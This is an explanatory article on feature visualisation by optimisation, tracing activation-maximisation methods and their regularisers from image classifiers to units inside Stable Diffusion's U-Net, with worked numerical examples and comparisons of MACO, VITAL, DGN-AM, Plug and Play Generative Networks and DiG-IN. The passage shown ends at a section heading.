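# Feature visualisation by optimisation in generative image models

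## Image generators, internal units and the idea of optimising an image

Feature visualisation by optimisation, also called activation maximisation, is a technique for finding out what a part of a neural network responds to. A program starts from an image, often random noise, and changes it in small steps so that the chosen part responds more and more strongly. A person then looks at the resulting image. Researchers developed the technique on networks that recognise images, such as classifiers that sort photographs into categories, and most of the evidence about its strengths and failures comes from those networks. Researchers have only recently applied it to the inside of modern image generators. In May 2026, *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) adapted it to latent diffusion models, the family of text-to-image systems that includes Stable Diffusion.

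### Activations, channels and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, sums the products, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a particular input. In image networks, they usually form a grid with a list of numbers at each position. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) recorded a layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose output has the shape 16 × 16 × 1280. It has 1280 numbers at each of 256 positions, or 327,680 activations each time the network runs.

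A channel is one of those 1280 coordinates, measured at every position. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to each patch of the previous layer, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) explains for a recognition network. A channel in such a layer is in effect a single detector applied across the whole image, and its activations form a small map of where the detector responds.

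"Neuron" is a looser word, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) use interchangeably with "unit" and "feature" in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. In a stricter sense, a neuron is a hidden unit whose output passes through its own nonlinearity. Some channels don't qualify, because their layers end by adding or mixing numbers with no nonlinearity afterwards.

The 1280 numbers at one position also form a vector, h. A direction is a vector v of the same length, and its activation at that position is the dot product

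h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

With three channels instead of 1280, take h = (2, −1, 3) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The direction's activation is 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. A channel is the special case where v has one 1 and zeros elsewhere, so v = (0, 0, 1) gives the third channel's value, 3. Directions matter because a network may spread one concept over many channels. One way to look for such concepts is with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a layer's activations.

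### Maximising an activation

Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives the image x. The basic problem is then

x* = argmax a(x)

or in words: find the image for which a is largest. The symbol a can stand for one channel at one position, a channel averaged over all positions, or the dot product with a direction. It can also stand for the sum of squared activations over a whole layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, compared several such objectives on the recognition network GoogLeNet and made most of their images with the whole-channel version.

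For a unit deep in a network no formula yields the answer, so the program climbs towards it. The gradient ∇a(x) lists, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose a little. Gradient ascent repeats the update

x ← x + η ∇a(x)

where η is the step size. The gradient comes from backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves to train networks. Training changes the weights to suit the images, whereas here, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the weights stay frozen and the image changes. The run ends after a set number of steps or once the activation passes a threshold.

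An "image" of two pixels is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the unit be a(x) = 3x₁ − x₂, whose gradient is (3, −1) everywhere, and let η be 0.1:

Start: x = (0.2, 0.5), a = 0.1  
After one step: x = (0.5, 0.4), a = 1.1

Every further step adds another 1.0 to the activation, without end, so the problem needs a limit. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which introduced the method, searched only among inputs of a fixed length ‖x‖ = ρ. Under that limit, a linear unit has an exact solution, an input proportional to the unit's weights. For the toy unit with ρ = 1, this is roughly (0.95, −0.32), with an activation of √10, about 3.16. Researchers could already display first-layer weights as pictures. Activation maximisation produces the same pictures for that layer, and it also works in later layers, whose weights do not connect directly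 to pixels and so cannot be displayed as pictures.

In those later layers the gradient changes as the image changes, and the unit's activation has many local maxima. Gradient ascent finds a nearby maximum, which may not be the highest, and the starting image can affect which one it finds. Without constraints, ascent also tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but that people can't recognise as anything. Practitioners therefore add regularisers, which are penalties or operations that discourage such noise.

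### From digits to DeepDream

Erhan and colleagues worked with handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and patches of natural photographs of 12 × 12 pixels. One of the two networks they studied, a deep belief net, was a very simple generative model that could produce new samples, so the method was applied to a generator from the start. For each unit they ran the ascent from nine random starting images and found, to their surprise, that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This was no longer true on 20 × 20 patches. They suspected that the method had worked on the smaller data because the data were simple.

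Because a deep belief net can generate images, Erhan and colleagues could make a comparison that a recognition network would not allow. They fixed a unit at 1, sampled images from the net, and compared the samples with the optimised images. The samples resembled training examples, such as complete digits, while the optimised images looked more like parts of digits. They thought the optimised images might show more accurately what the single unit does, since many other units contribute to a complete sample.

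The main line of work then moved to networks that recognise images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied gradient ascent in image space to convolutional classifiers. In *Inceptionism* (2015), Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka started from noise and optimised towards classes such as "banana". The results were poor until they required the image to share some statistics with natural images, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. Their pictures of dumbbells included muscular arms, a sign that the classifier had learned what often appears with dumbbells as well as the dumbbells themselves. They also started from photographs and amplified whatever a whole layer already detected in them, a variant that became famous as DeepDream. In 2017, Olah and colleagues brought the scattered techniques together and visualised all of GoogLeNet's channels.

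### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise from it in many steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained theirs as follows. Take a training image x₀, pick a time-step t between 1 and 1000 at random, and mix the image with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The network receives the mixture xₜ and t, and must predict the added noise ε. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and ε.

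The values ᾱₜ come from the noise schedule, which sets how much noise each time-step has. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, the noise variance added at each step, βₜ, rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, and ᾱₜ is the product of (1 − β) over all steps up to t. At t = 100, the image has a weight of about 0.95 in the mixture and the noise has a weight of about 0.32. At t = 500, the weights are about 0.28 and 0.96, and at t = 1000 almost nothing of the image remains.

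Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise at t = 1000. At each step down to t = 1, the network predicts the noise, and the sampler subtracts a portion of it and adds a little fresh noise. High time-steps therefore come early in generation. The same weights are used at every step, and the network takes the time-step as an extra input that indicates the noise level. Samplers often skip most of the 1000 steps; Cywiński and Deja collected their activations over 50 steps.

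Running a diffusion model on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, noted that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail nobody perceives, and that the strongest diffusion models of the time often took hundreds of GPU days to train. They split the work between an autoencoder and a diffusion model. The autoencoder, trained beforehand, has an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller array, called the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into an image. The diffusion model adds noise to latents and removes it from them, without working on the full-size image, and the decoder runs once at the end.

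Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on images of 512 × 512 pixels. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, its encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and gives the latent four channels. The latent is a 4 × 64 × 64 array of 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 colour values in the image, a 48-fold reduction. The compression loses some detail.

The denoising network in this model is a U-Net. Its layers lower the resolution of the grid in stages and then raise it again, with direct links between stages of equal resolution. The 16 × 16 × 1280 layer mentioned above, up1.1 for short, is in the half that raises the resolution. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, and cross-attention layers inside the U-Net give each grid position a weighted mixture of these vectors, with weights that depend on the grid's values at that position. An activation a(z, t, c)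 inside the U-Net therefore depends on the noisy latent z, the time-step t and the prompt c, whereas an activation a(x) in a recognition network depends only on the input x.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an older design built on a U-Net. Most modern latent diffusion models replace the U-Net with a transformer, as Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) observe in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, and treat the latent as a sequence of patches. The same vocabulary can be used for transformers. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) call each hidden dimension of a transformer a channel and optimise images for it, though in a recognition network rather than a generator. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested their method only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it is not known how well it would work on newer generators.

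### Dataset examples and steering

Instead of optimising an image, a researcher can look for dataset examples. These are images that strongly activate a feature, either existing ones or ones generated from a set of prompts. To find them, the researcher runs the model over a large collection, records the feature's activation on each image and inspects the highest-ranked ones. The images are realistic, and the researcher can also inspect examples that activate the feature moderately. Olah and colleagues count this range as a real advantage over optimisation. Nguyen and colleagues list the drawbacks. The search is laborious, the collection may lack the most informative images, and someone has to work out what many examples have in common. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, a researcher also can't tell from that photograph whether the bird or the branch is responsible.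 Optimisation can help with this last problem, because the ascent doesn't favour adding a branch that does nothing for the activation. But it may still add a companion object, as with the dumbbells with arms, if the network's response has come to depend on that object.

Steering works on the output side. During generation the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction v to the layer's activations h at every position,

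h ← h + λv

and lets the remaining layers and time-steps run as usual. Comparing the result with the unsteered picture shows what the feature does to the image. Cywiński and Deja used a related intervention to make Stable Diffusion forget a concept: they multiplied the relevant features by a negative number and left the others alone. Steering thus tests a causal claim, which dataset examples cannot do, but it concerns the consequences of an activation. The input that would have produced the activation in the first place remains unknown, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski give this as a reason for wanting optimisation as well.

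### The generator as object and the generator as tool

Papers that combine image generators with activation maximisation often study some other network. The unit of interest belongs to a classifier, and the generator's job is to supply plausible images. Nguyen and colleagues describe the arrangement with the formula

h* = argmax a(G(h))

in which G is the generator, h is now the code that goes into it, and a is a unit in the classifier. The program adjusts the code, so every candidate is something the generator can draw. *DEXTER* (2025) does this with a diffusion model. There the program adjusts a text prompt, the frozen diffusion model turns the prompt into a picture, and the activation of a classifier's neuron scores the picture. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that a prompt cannot carry all the information in an image, and that the loss is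 worst for units inside the network. Its own proposal likewise concerns the units of a vision model outside the generator.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski study the generator itself, so the activation a that they maximise belongs to a channel or a learned feature inside Stable Diffusion's U-Net. *DEXTER* instead uses a diffusion model to study a classifier. A clear image from it is evidence about the classifier's neuron, as far as the diffusion model can portray what the neuron responds to, but not about the diffusion model's own units. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also use the generator as a tool, steering the model they are studying to produce a starting image for each optimisation. This image is a first guess at what the unit responds to.

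### Why the method came late to diffusion models

*Feature Visualization* appeared almost nine years before its counterpart for latent diffusion. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the difficulty of adapting the method to two properties of these models, the repeated denoising and the compressed latent. A classifier computes a unit's activation once per image, but a diffusion model computes it again at every time-step. The same feature may be active for different reasons early and late, so a complete account of one feature in Stable Diffusion 1.5 would take 1000 visualisations. The U-Net is also trained to expect a particular proportion of noise at each time-step, which a clean optimised image does not match. The compressed latent complicates the choice of what to optimise. Optimising pixels requires sending gradients through the autoencoder as well, which made the procedure about ten times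 slower in their set-up. Optimising the latent directly avoids this slowdown but can push its values outside the range the decoder was trained on, which makes the decoded picture oversaturated.

There was probably also less need for feature visualisation, since a generator already produces pictures and researchers had other methods, such as maps of which image regions attend to which words of the prompt. Good candidate features were scarce too. In January 2025 Cywiński and Deja could name only a few studies that had trained sparse autoencoders on text-to-image diffusion models. They released their own for the layer up1.1, which Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose partly because the trained autoencoder already existed.

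## Why plain gradient ascent produces noise, and what regularisers do

Gradient ascent without a regulariser produces noise that is hard to remove. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues report that the noise remained even when they carefully tuned the step size. Longer runs revealed some of what a unit detects, but noise still dominated the image.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski call such results adversarial maxima. The unit's activation peaks, but the image contains nothing a person would connect with the unit. The name comes from adversarial examples, images with small, deliberate changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier answer wrongly.

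### Many small changes add up

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for recognition networks, consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose these run from 0 to 1, and a linear unit gives each a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If the program shifts every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation, the activation rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, but hardly anyone would notice the change in the image. Shifting every number in a 10 × 10 patch by a full 1.0 would be obvious, but would raise the activation by only 3. Gradient ascent adjusts all the numbers at once, so it readily produces faint changes across the whole image. Deep units aren't linear, but they behave roughly linearly over a small step.

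Training does little to stop units from responding to noise. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) describes recognition networks as essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images they learned from. Most points in the 150,528-dimensional input space look like static, and no training example penalised a unit for responding to them.

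### Checkerboards in the gradient

The noise is mostly high-frequency, meaning that it alternates over very short distances. Part of it comes from how convolutional networks shrink and enlarge their grids, as Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explained in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. A convolution with a stride of 2 applies its detector at every second position. If the detector is three pixels wide, its windows cover pixels 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and so on. Pixels 3 and 5 each lie in two windows, while pixels 4 and 6 lie in only one. Backpropagation adds up the contributions from all the windows, so pixels 3 and 5 receive twice as many. In two dimensions the unevenness multiplies, and some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others. The gradient then contains a checkerboard pattern unrelated to what activates the unit.

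Many generators enlarge their grids with upsampling convolutions. These have the same uneven overlap in the forward direction, so the checkerboard appears in the generated picture. Odena and colleagues saw it even in untrained generators with random weights. It disappeared when they enlarged the grid by copying neighbouring values and then applied an ordinary convolution. They suspected that max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, adds a second, less regular kind of high-frequency noise.

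These effects can compound from layer to layer, which helps explain why deep units are harder to visualise than shallow ones. Szokalski and Modrzejewski got clear geometric and colour patterns from early convolutional layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a basic version of their method, but they needed regularisers and a carefully chosen starting image for the deeper layer up1.1.

These patterns must depend on what a network has learned as well as on its architecture. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that networks trained to resist adversarial examples produce them less often. Zhu and Cangelosi cite evidence that recognition networks use high-frequency detail that people don't perceive. If so, some of the "noise" accurately shows what the unit responds to, even though people can't interpret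 it.

### Penalising differences between neighbours

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the objective:

x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here R(x) is large for implausible images, and λ sets how much plausibility counts against activation. The best-known penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used the form

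R(x) = Σ [ (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² ]^(β/2)

where i and j number the rows and columns. Szokalski and Modrzejewski used a simpler version, which sums the absolute differences and divides by the number of positions.

Three patches of 3 × 3 pixels, each with values ranging from 0 to 1, show what the penalty does. Each row of the ramp is 0, 0.5, 1, and each row of the edge is 0, 0, 1. The checkerboard alternates between 1 and 0.

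| Patch | Sum of absolute differences | Sum of squared differences (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 3 | 1.5 |
| Edge | 3 | 3 |
| Checkerboard | 12 | 12 |

Both versions penalise the checkerboard most. When the absolute differences are summed and divided by the nine positions, the penalty is 1.33 for the checkerboard and 0.33 for the ramp. At λ = 0.5, the checkerboard's activation must therefore exceed the ramp's by more than 0.5 for the checkerboard to have the higher objective.

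Absolute differences measure only the total change in brightness, so a sharp edge gets no larger a penalty than a gentle ramp. With squared differences, the edge's penalty is twice the ramp's. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from a recognition network's activations, the results had isolated spikes with β = 1. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but made the edges look washed out.

Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. It acts as a penalty that grows with frequency, and it suppresses real edges along with the noise. *Feature Visualization* mentions the bilateral filter, a blur that preserves strong edges, as a slight improvement.

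In Stable Diffusion, a light total variation penalty gave cleaner pictures for most of the six raw channels that Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared. Channel 26 was an exception, because every penalty strength they tried smoothed away its characteristic fine, feather-like texture. Features from a sparse autoencoder were more sensitive. Even the lightest penalty washed out structure in most of them, so their final settings include no total variation penalty.

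### Jitter, rotation and scaling

Another approach is to require that the image still works after small movements. At each step the program draws a random transformation τ, such as a shift, a rotation or a change of scale, and computes the gradient for the transformed image. Over many steps this approximates

x* = argmax E[ a(τ(x)) ]

where E is the average over the random transformations. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its activation when it moves, while a dog's ear moved by three pixels is still a dog's ear.

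Random shifts of the image, known as jitter, also counteract the checkerboard gradient. The uneven overlap is fixed to the network's grid, so moving the image by one pixel gives the extra weight to different pixels, and over many steps the differences largely cancel. Odena and colleagues found that DeepDream produced much weaker artefacts when the network's position changed at each step than when it stayed fixed. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter produced larger and crisper structures for the "tree frog" unit of AlexNet, an early recognition network.

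*Feature Visualization* used small transformations: shifts of up to 16 pixels and then up to 8 more, scaling by at most 5 per cent, and rotation by at most 5 degrees. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also got their best results on most raw channels with mild settings, shifting the latent by one position, or about eight image pixels. Dense repeating artefacts remained without transformations, while shifts of 16 positions and rotations of 45 degrees removed most of the recognisable structure.

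Practitioners often combine these remedies. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) discusses five earlier regularisers, including Gaussian blur and a limit on extreme pixel values, and uses total variation and jitter in its own visualisations of an AlexNet variant.

### Reshaping the gradient

A program can also leave the objective unchanged and modify the gradient before each step. Gradient blurring smooths the gradient with a Gaussian filter. In the version that Szokalski and Modrzejewski adopted, the blur weakens during the run, so coarse shapes form first and fine detail comes later.

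Spectral filtering works on frequencies directly. The Fourier transform, written F, splits the gradient g into wave patterns of different widths. The program divides each pattern by its frequency f and transforms the result back:

g ← F⁻¹( F(g) / f )

On a latent 64 positions wide, stripes that alternate at every position have 32 cycles across it. The filter reduces them to 1/32 of their strength and leaves a wave with a single cycle unchanged. In the Stable Diffusion tests, it improved or matched the result for five of six raw channels and all six dictionary features. On the remaining channel, it washed out some of the colour.

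Another method in the same group is to optimise the image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels, with frequencies rescaled to have equal energy. *Feature Visualization* does this and also removes the correlations between colour channels. The general term for this approach is preconditioning.

Preconditioning changes how quickly gradient ascent approaches the optimum but, unlike a penalty, doesn't move it. Let v be the strength of some fine pattern in the image, and let the activation be a(v) = 8v − v², which is highest at v = 4. Subtracting a penalty of v² gives the objective 8v − 2v², which is highest at v = 2, so the best image contains half as much of the pattern. Preconditioning that multiplies the gradient by 0.1 leaves the maximum at v = 4 but slows the approach. Starting from v = 0 with a step size of 0.1, ordinary ascent reaches 3.57 after ten steps, while the preconditioned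 version reaches 0.73 after ten steps and 3.93 after 200.

In practice the distinction is less clear. Runs stop early, so a pattern that grows slowly may never become visible. A different route can also end at a different local maximum. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether their preconditioner only sped up the ascent or also acted as a regulariser. Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose 100 steps because, at the larger step sizes, runs of 1000 or 2000 steps produced visible high-frequency artefacts, as one would expect if reshaping the gradient mostly delays the noise.

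### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

These remedies worked well on GoogLeNet and similar networks, but less reliably on later ones. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) applied total variation, jitter, random colour shifts and added noise together to vision transformers, recognition networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. They got readable images for the wide hidden layers, which have 3072 units per patch, but high-frequency patterns still dominated the images for the keys, queries and values, the 768-number vectors that the attention layers use. They think these vectors pack too many concepts into too few numbers, in which case no regulariser can make up for a poor choice of unit.

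Fel and colleagues examined the spectra of optimised images. They applied the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* to a vision transformer, generating ten images for each of the 1000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, these images had far more energy at high frequencies than real photographs. The excess did not appear with the older networks LeNet and VGG.

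Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), makes the excess impossible. Each wave pattern in an image has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases:

φ* = argmax E[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)))) ]

The program starts with random phases. At each of 256 steps, it builds the image with the inverse Fourier transform, applies a random crop and a little noise, and uses the gradient to update the phases. It keeps the magnitudes r fixed because, in experiments, people recognised objects mainly by phase. Fixing r also removes the need for a penalty weight λ and halves the number of values to optimise.

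Fel and colleagues tested MACO on 500 ImageNet classes with three recognition networks, FlexiViT, ViT and ResNetV2. One measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the features of generated and real images are more alike. MACO scored 231, 242 and 313 on the three networks, modestly better than the Fourier method's 250, 258 and 318. The difference was larger when other classifiers had to name the class. VGG16 correctly classified 90 per cent of the images generated from ResNetV2 with MACO, and 20 per cent of those generated with the Fourier method. In another experiment, 174 people predicted which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more. Their odds of answering correctly were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as high with MACO images as with Fourier images.

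All these scores concern output units, which stand for known classes. For channels inside the networks, Fel and colleagues offer only example pictures.

Fixing the magnitudes was evidently not enough to make MACO's images realistic, and much of the realism depended on the random crops and noise. In the FlexiViT ablation, removing these along with a display mask raised MACO's FID from 211 to 325, slightly worse than the 313 of the Fourier method without its own transformations. Removing them also raised the class unit's activation from about 5 to 12, so the more plausible images activated the unit less strongly.

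### Matching real activations: VITAL

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) largely abandon maximisation. They instead optimise an image so that its activations inside the network have the same distribution as those of a set of real reference images. For a class unit, the references are random photographs of the class. For an internal unit, they are the image patches that activate it most.

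The comparison runs channel by channel at a few layers. The program sorts the channel's values over all positions, for the generated image and for the references, and pairs them by rank. Suppose a channel has four positions, with values (5, 1, 4, 6) for the generated image and (0, 2, 0, 7) for a reference. The largest value, 6, gets the target 7, the next largest, 5, gets 2, and the other two get 0. In their original positions the targets are (2, 0, 0, 7), and the loss is the mean squared difference:

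(3² + 1² + 4² + 1²) / 4 = 6.75

If there are several references, the program averages their sorted values before matching. The matching depends on how often high values occur, but not on where they occur in the image. This discourages the repeated eyes and beaks typical of ordinary feature visualisation, because a real photograph seldom activates a channel strongly in so many places.

If grass appears in most of the patches that activate an internal unit such as a beak detector, simple matching would also reproduce the grass. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the target unit. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes these scores by passing the unit's activation backwards through the network. VITAL also keeps penalties on total variation and large pixel values.

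Görgün and colleagues tested five recognition networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet50, DenseNet121, ConvNeXt-base and two large vision transformers. The table gives the results for two of these networks. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, had to choose the right class name. DeepInversion, an earlier method for class units that also uses feature statistics, doesn't work on the transformers.

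| Network and method | Network's own accuracy (%) | FID | CLIP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Fourier | 21.3 | 422 | 6.7 |
| ResNet50, MACO | 29.4 | 361 | 12.9 |
| ResNet50, DeepInversion | 100.0 | 36 | 29.9 |
| ResNet50, VITAL | 99.9 | 59 | 66.6 |
| ViT-L-32, Fourier | 17.0 | 1983 | 10.3 |
| ViT-L-32, MACO | 24.9 | 2319 | 17.5 |
| ViT-L-32, VITAL | 89.6 | 147 | 56.0 |

CLIP scored nearly as well on VITAL's images as on real photographs, where it scored 69.1 per cent for the ResNet50 set and 65.8 per cent for the ViT-L-32 set. In a study with 58 people, VITAL did better than the competing methods on all three tasks. VITAL took about 40 seconds to produce an image for a class and two to three minutes for an internal unit, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for a MACO image.

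The FID deserves little weight here because VITAL optimises something close to it, as Görgün and colleagues partly acknowledge. The CLIP results are better evidence that the pictures are recognisable, but VITAL starts from photographs of the class, so some of that recognisability comes from the photographs. For an internal unit, VITAL uses reference patches in the same way. It therefore shares the main weakness of dataset examples, since a pattern missing from the collection is unlikely to appear in the visualisation.

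Both methods come from work on recognition networks. For Stable Diffusion, Szokalski and Modrzejewski instead used the older methods and added two penalties on the latent's values.

### How much of the picture comes from the regulariser

With all these methods, some of what appears in the image may come from the regulariser rather than the feature. Total variation favours flat areas, MACO gives every image the average spectrum of ImageNet, and VITAL makes images more like its reference photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing some features accurately, including spurious ones, might require an image whose spectrum differs from that of natural images. MACO can't produce such an image. The lost feathers of channel 26 are a small example of the same problem inside a generator.

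A good argument for the simple regularisers is that they contain no information about objects. A rule about neighbouring pixels doesn't encode what a rose or a cable looks like. If two units produce different objects under identical settings and from the same random noise, the difference must come from the units. This argument is weaker for VITAL, whose references differ from unit to unit, and for methods that start from a picture of the suspected feature. It fails almost completely for learned generators, which can supply whole objects themselves.

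Even a simple regulariser can affect which object appears. Under weak regularisation, dictionary feature 14 in Stable Diffusion gave a muddy texture like a crowd. Stronger random transformations gave clear, cable-like shapes, and the two penalties on the latent's values could produce the same change. Szokalski and Modrzejewski infer that the regularisers helped the ascent escape an uninterpretable local maximum. That is plausible, but they chose their settings by looking for the better picture, which favours clear images whether or not they are faithful. Cables also appear in the feature's dataset examples, which were not produced using regularisers, and this is stronger evidence that the cable-like shapes are faithful to the feature.

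## Searching through an image generator instead of pixel space

Hand-written regularisers can make an image smoother, but they contain no information about how the parts of an object fit together. In the bell pepper example from the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, images optimised in pixel space tend to show scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. A trained image generator has learned what whole objects look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, therefore optimised the input of a generator instead of the pixels. The unit they visualised still belonged to a recognition network, as it does in the later methods that use diffusion models.

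### DGN-AM: optimising a code

Deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM) uses a generator G that turns a code h of 4096 numbers into a picture. In training, each code was the set of activations that a photograph produced in the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and G learned to rebuild the photograph from it. Training also rewarded G for pictures that a second network, the discriminator, could not distinguish from real ones.

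The program looks for

h* = argmax [ a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖ ]

with λ = 0.005, by repeating the update

h ← h + η [ Jᵀ∇a(x) − λ∇‖h‖ ], where x = G(h)

Here ∇a(x) is the usual gradient with respect to the pixels, and the matrix J contains the rate at which each pixel changes with each number in the code. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit through the recognition network to the image, then through the generator to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed. The program keeps each number in the code between zero and three standard deviations, measured over real images. This limit improved the pictures considerably.

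The two-pixel unit a(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ shows how a generator changes the optimisation. In pixel space, following the gradient (3, −1) brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. Suppose instead that the images come from a generator that can only produce two equal pixels, G(h) = (h, h). The gradient with respect to the code h is then 3 − 1 = 2. With η = 0.1 and no penalty, one step brightens both pixels from 0.2 to 0.4 and raises the activation from 0.4 to 0.8.

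Generators that inverted CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while those that inverted its fully connected layers produced coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in a convolutional layer's code affects only a small area of the picture, so the program has to tune many areas separately, with no overall plan for things like how many robins to show.

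DGN-AM produced pictures for output units of several recognition networks and for hidden units at every layer of a CaffeNet. For the hidden units, the pictures often agreed with those from an earlier method that used hand-written regularisers, and their colours and textures looked more realistic. Human and animal faces were an exception and came out badly. In a network that classifies scenes, the pictures for a unit that people had labelled a television detector also showed people on television. Picture quality fell when the target network's architecture differed more from CaffeNet's, as with GoogLeNet and especially ResNet.

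Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that produced the best-looking pictures, and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was. A clear picture from DGN-AM is therefore not evidence that the search found a stronger maximum.

### Plug and Play Generative Networks: gaining variety

DGN-AM often produced the same composition from different random starts. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept drawing a close-up against a green background. This resembled the nine training photographs with the highest activation, but ordinary photographs of cardoons vary much more. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, tackled the problem with a new update:

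h ← h + ε₁(R(h) − h) + ε₂ ∂log p(c | G(h))/∂h + noise

In the first term, R is a denoising autoencoder, a network that returns a cleaner version of a corrupted code. The difference R(h) − h points towards more typical codes. This difference is approximately proportional to the gradient of log p(h), the log-probability of the code, if the autoencoder was trained with a little Gaussian noise. The term therefore acts as a learned image prior, replacing DGN-AM's simple penalty on the length of h.

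The second term raises the log-probability of class c instead of its raw activation. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their 2019 survey that an image optimised for "hartebeest" can activate "impala" more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. The probability of "hartebeest" rises only if its activation increases relative to those of other classes. The third term adds random noise to move the search around.

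Using a separate autoencoder for R gave pictures much like DGN-AM's. The best version used the generator and CaffeNet together as R, passing the code through the generator and then back through CaffeNet. It used ε₁ = 0.00001, ε₂ = 1 and negligible noise (10⁻¹⁷), so the added variety must come mostly from the learned prior. A larger ε₁ made the pictures generic, with less of the chosen class in them.

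Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method to hidden unit 196 in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, which earlier work had identified as a face detector. The results showed a range that a single optimised picture could not, including various human faces, dog faces, and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house.

### DiG-IN: optimising the inputs of Stable Diffusion

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, replaced the older generator with Stable Diffusion. They used a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise along the way, so the finished picture depends only on the starting latent and the text inputs. There are two text inputs. At each time-step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise once with the encoded prompt C and once with an encoded empty text ∅, and then exaggerates the difference:

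ε̂ = ε(C) + w[ε(C) − ε(∅)]

DiG-IN optimises the starting latent together with separate values of C and ∅ for each time-step. The gradient runs from the classifier's neuron to the image, through the decoder, and back through all the denoising steps. Storing all the intermediate activations would take too much memory, so the program recomputes them when needed.

DiG-IN uses dataset examples to choose its starting prompt. A vision-language model lists the objects in the five training images that most activate the neuron, and Stable Diffusion generates eight images of each object. The search starts from the prompt whose images activate the neuron most on average.

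Augustin and colleagues visualised neurons in the last layer before the class outputs. In one classifier, they found four neurons that each responded to a different kind of water. The picture optimised for each neuron did not strongly activate the other three. Images generated from the plain prompt "a photograph of a water" activated the neurons much less than the best training images did, while the optimised pictures activated them more.

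Augustin and colleagues also started from real photographs and altered them to raise or lower a neuron's activation, with a penalty that discouraged changes to the main object. For a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand and lowering it removed the sand. They then measured how much of the activation came from outside the object. The share was 77 to 86 per cent for four neurons that people had labelled as background detectors, and 31 to 50 per cent for four labelled as object detectors. The penalty inflates the share for all eight neurons because it pushes changes into the background, but the gap between the two groups still agrees with the labels.

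### DiffExplainer and DEXTER: optimising a prompt

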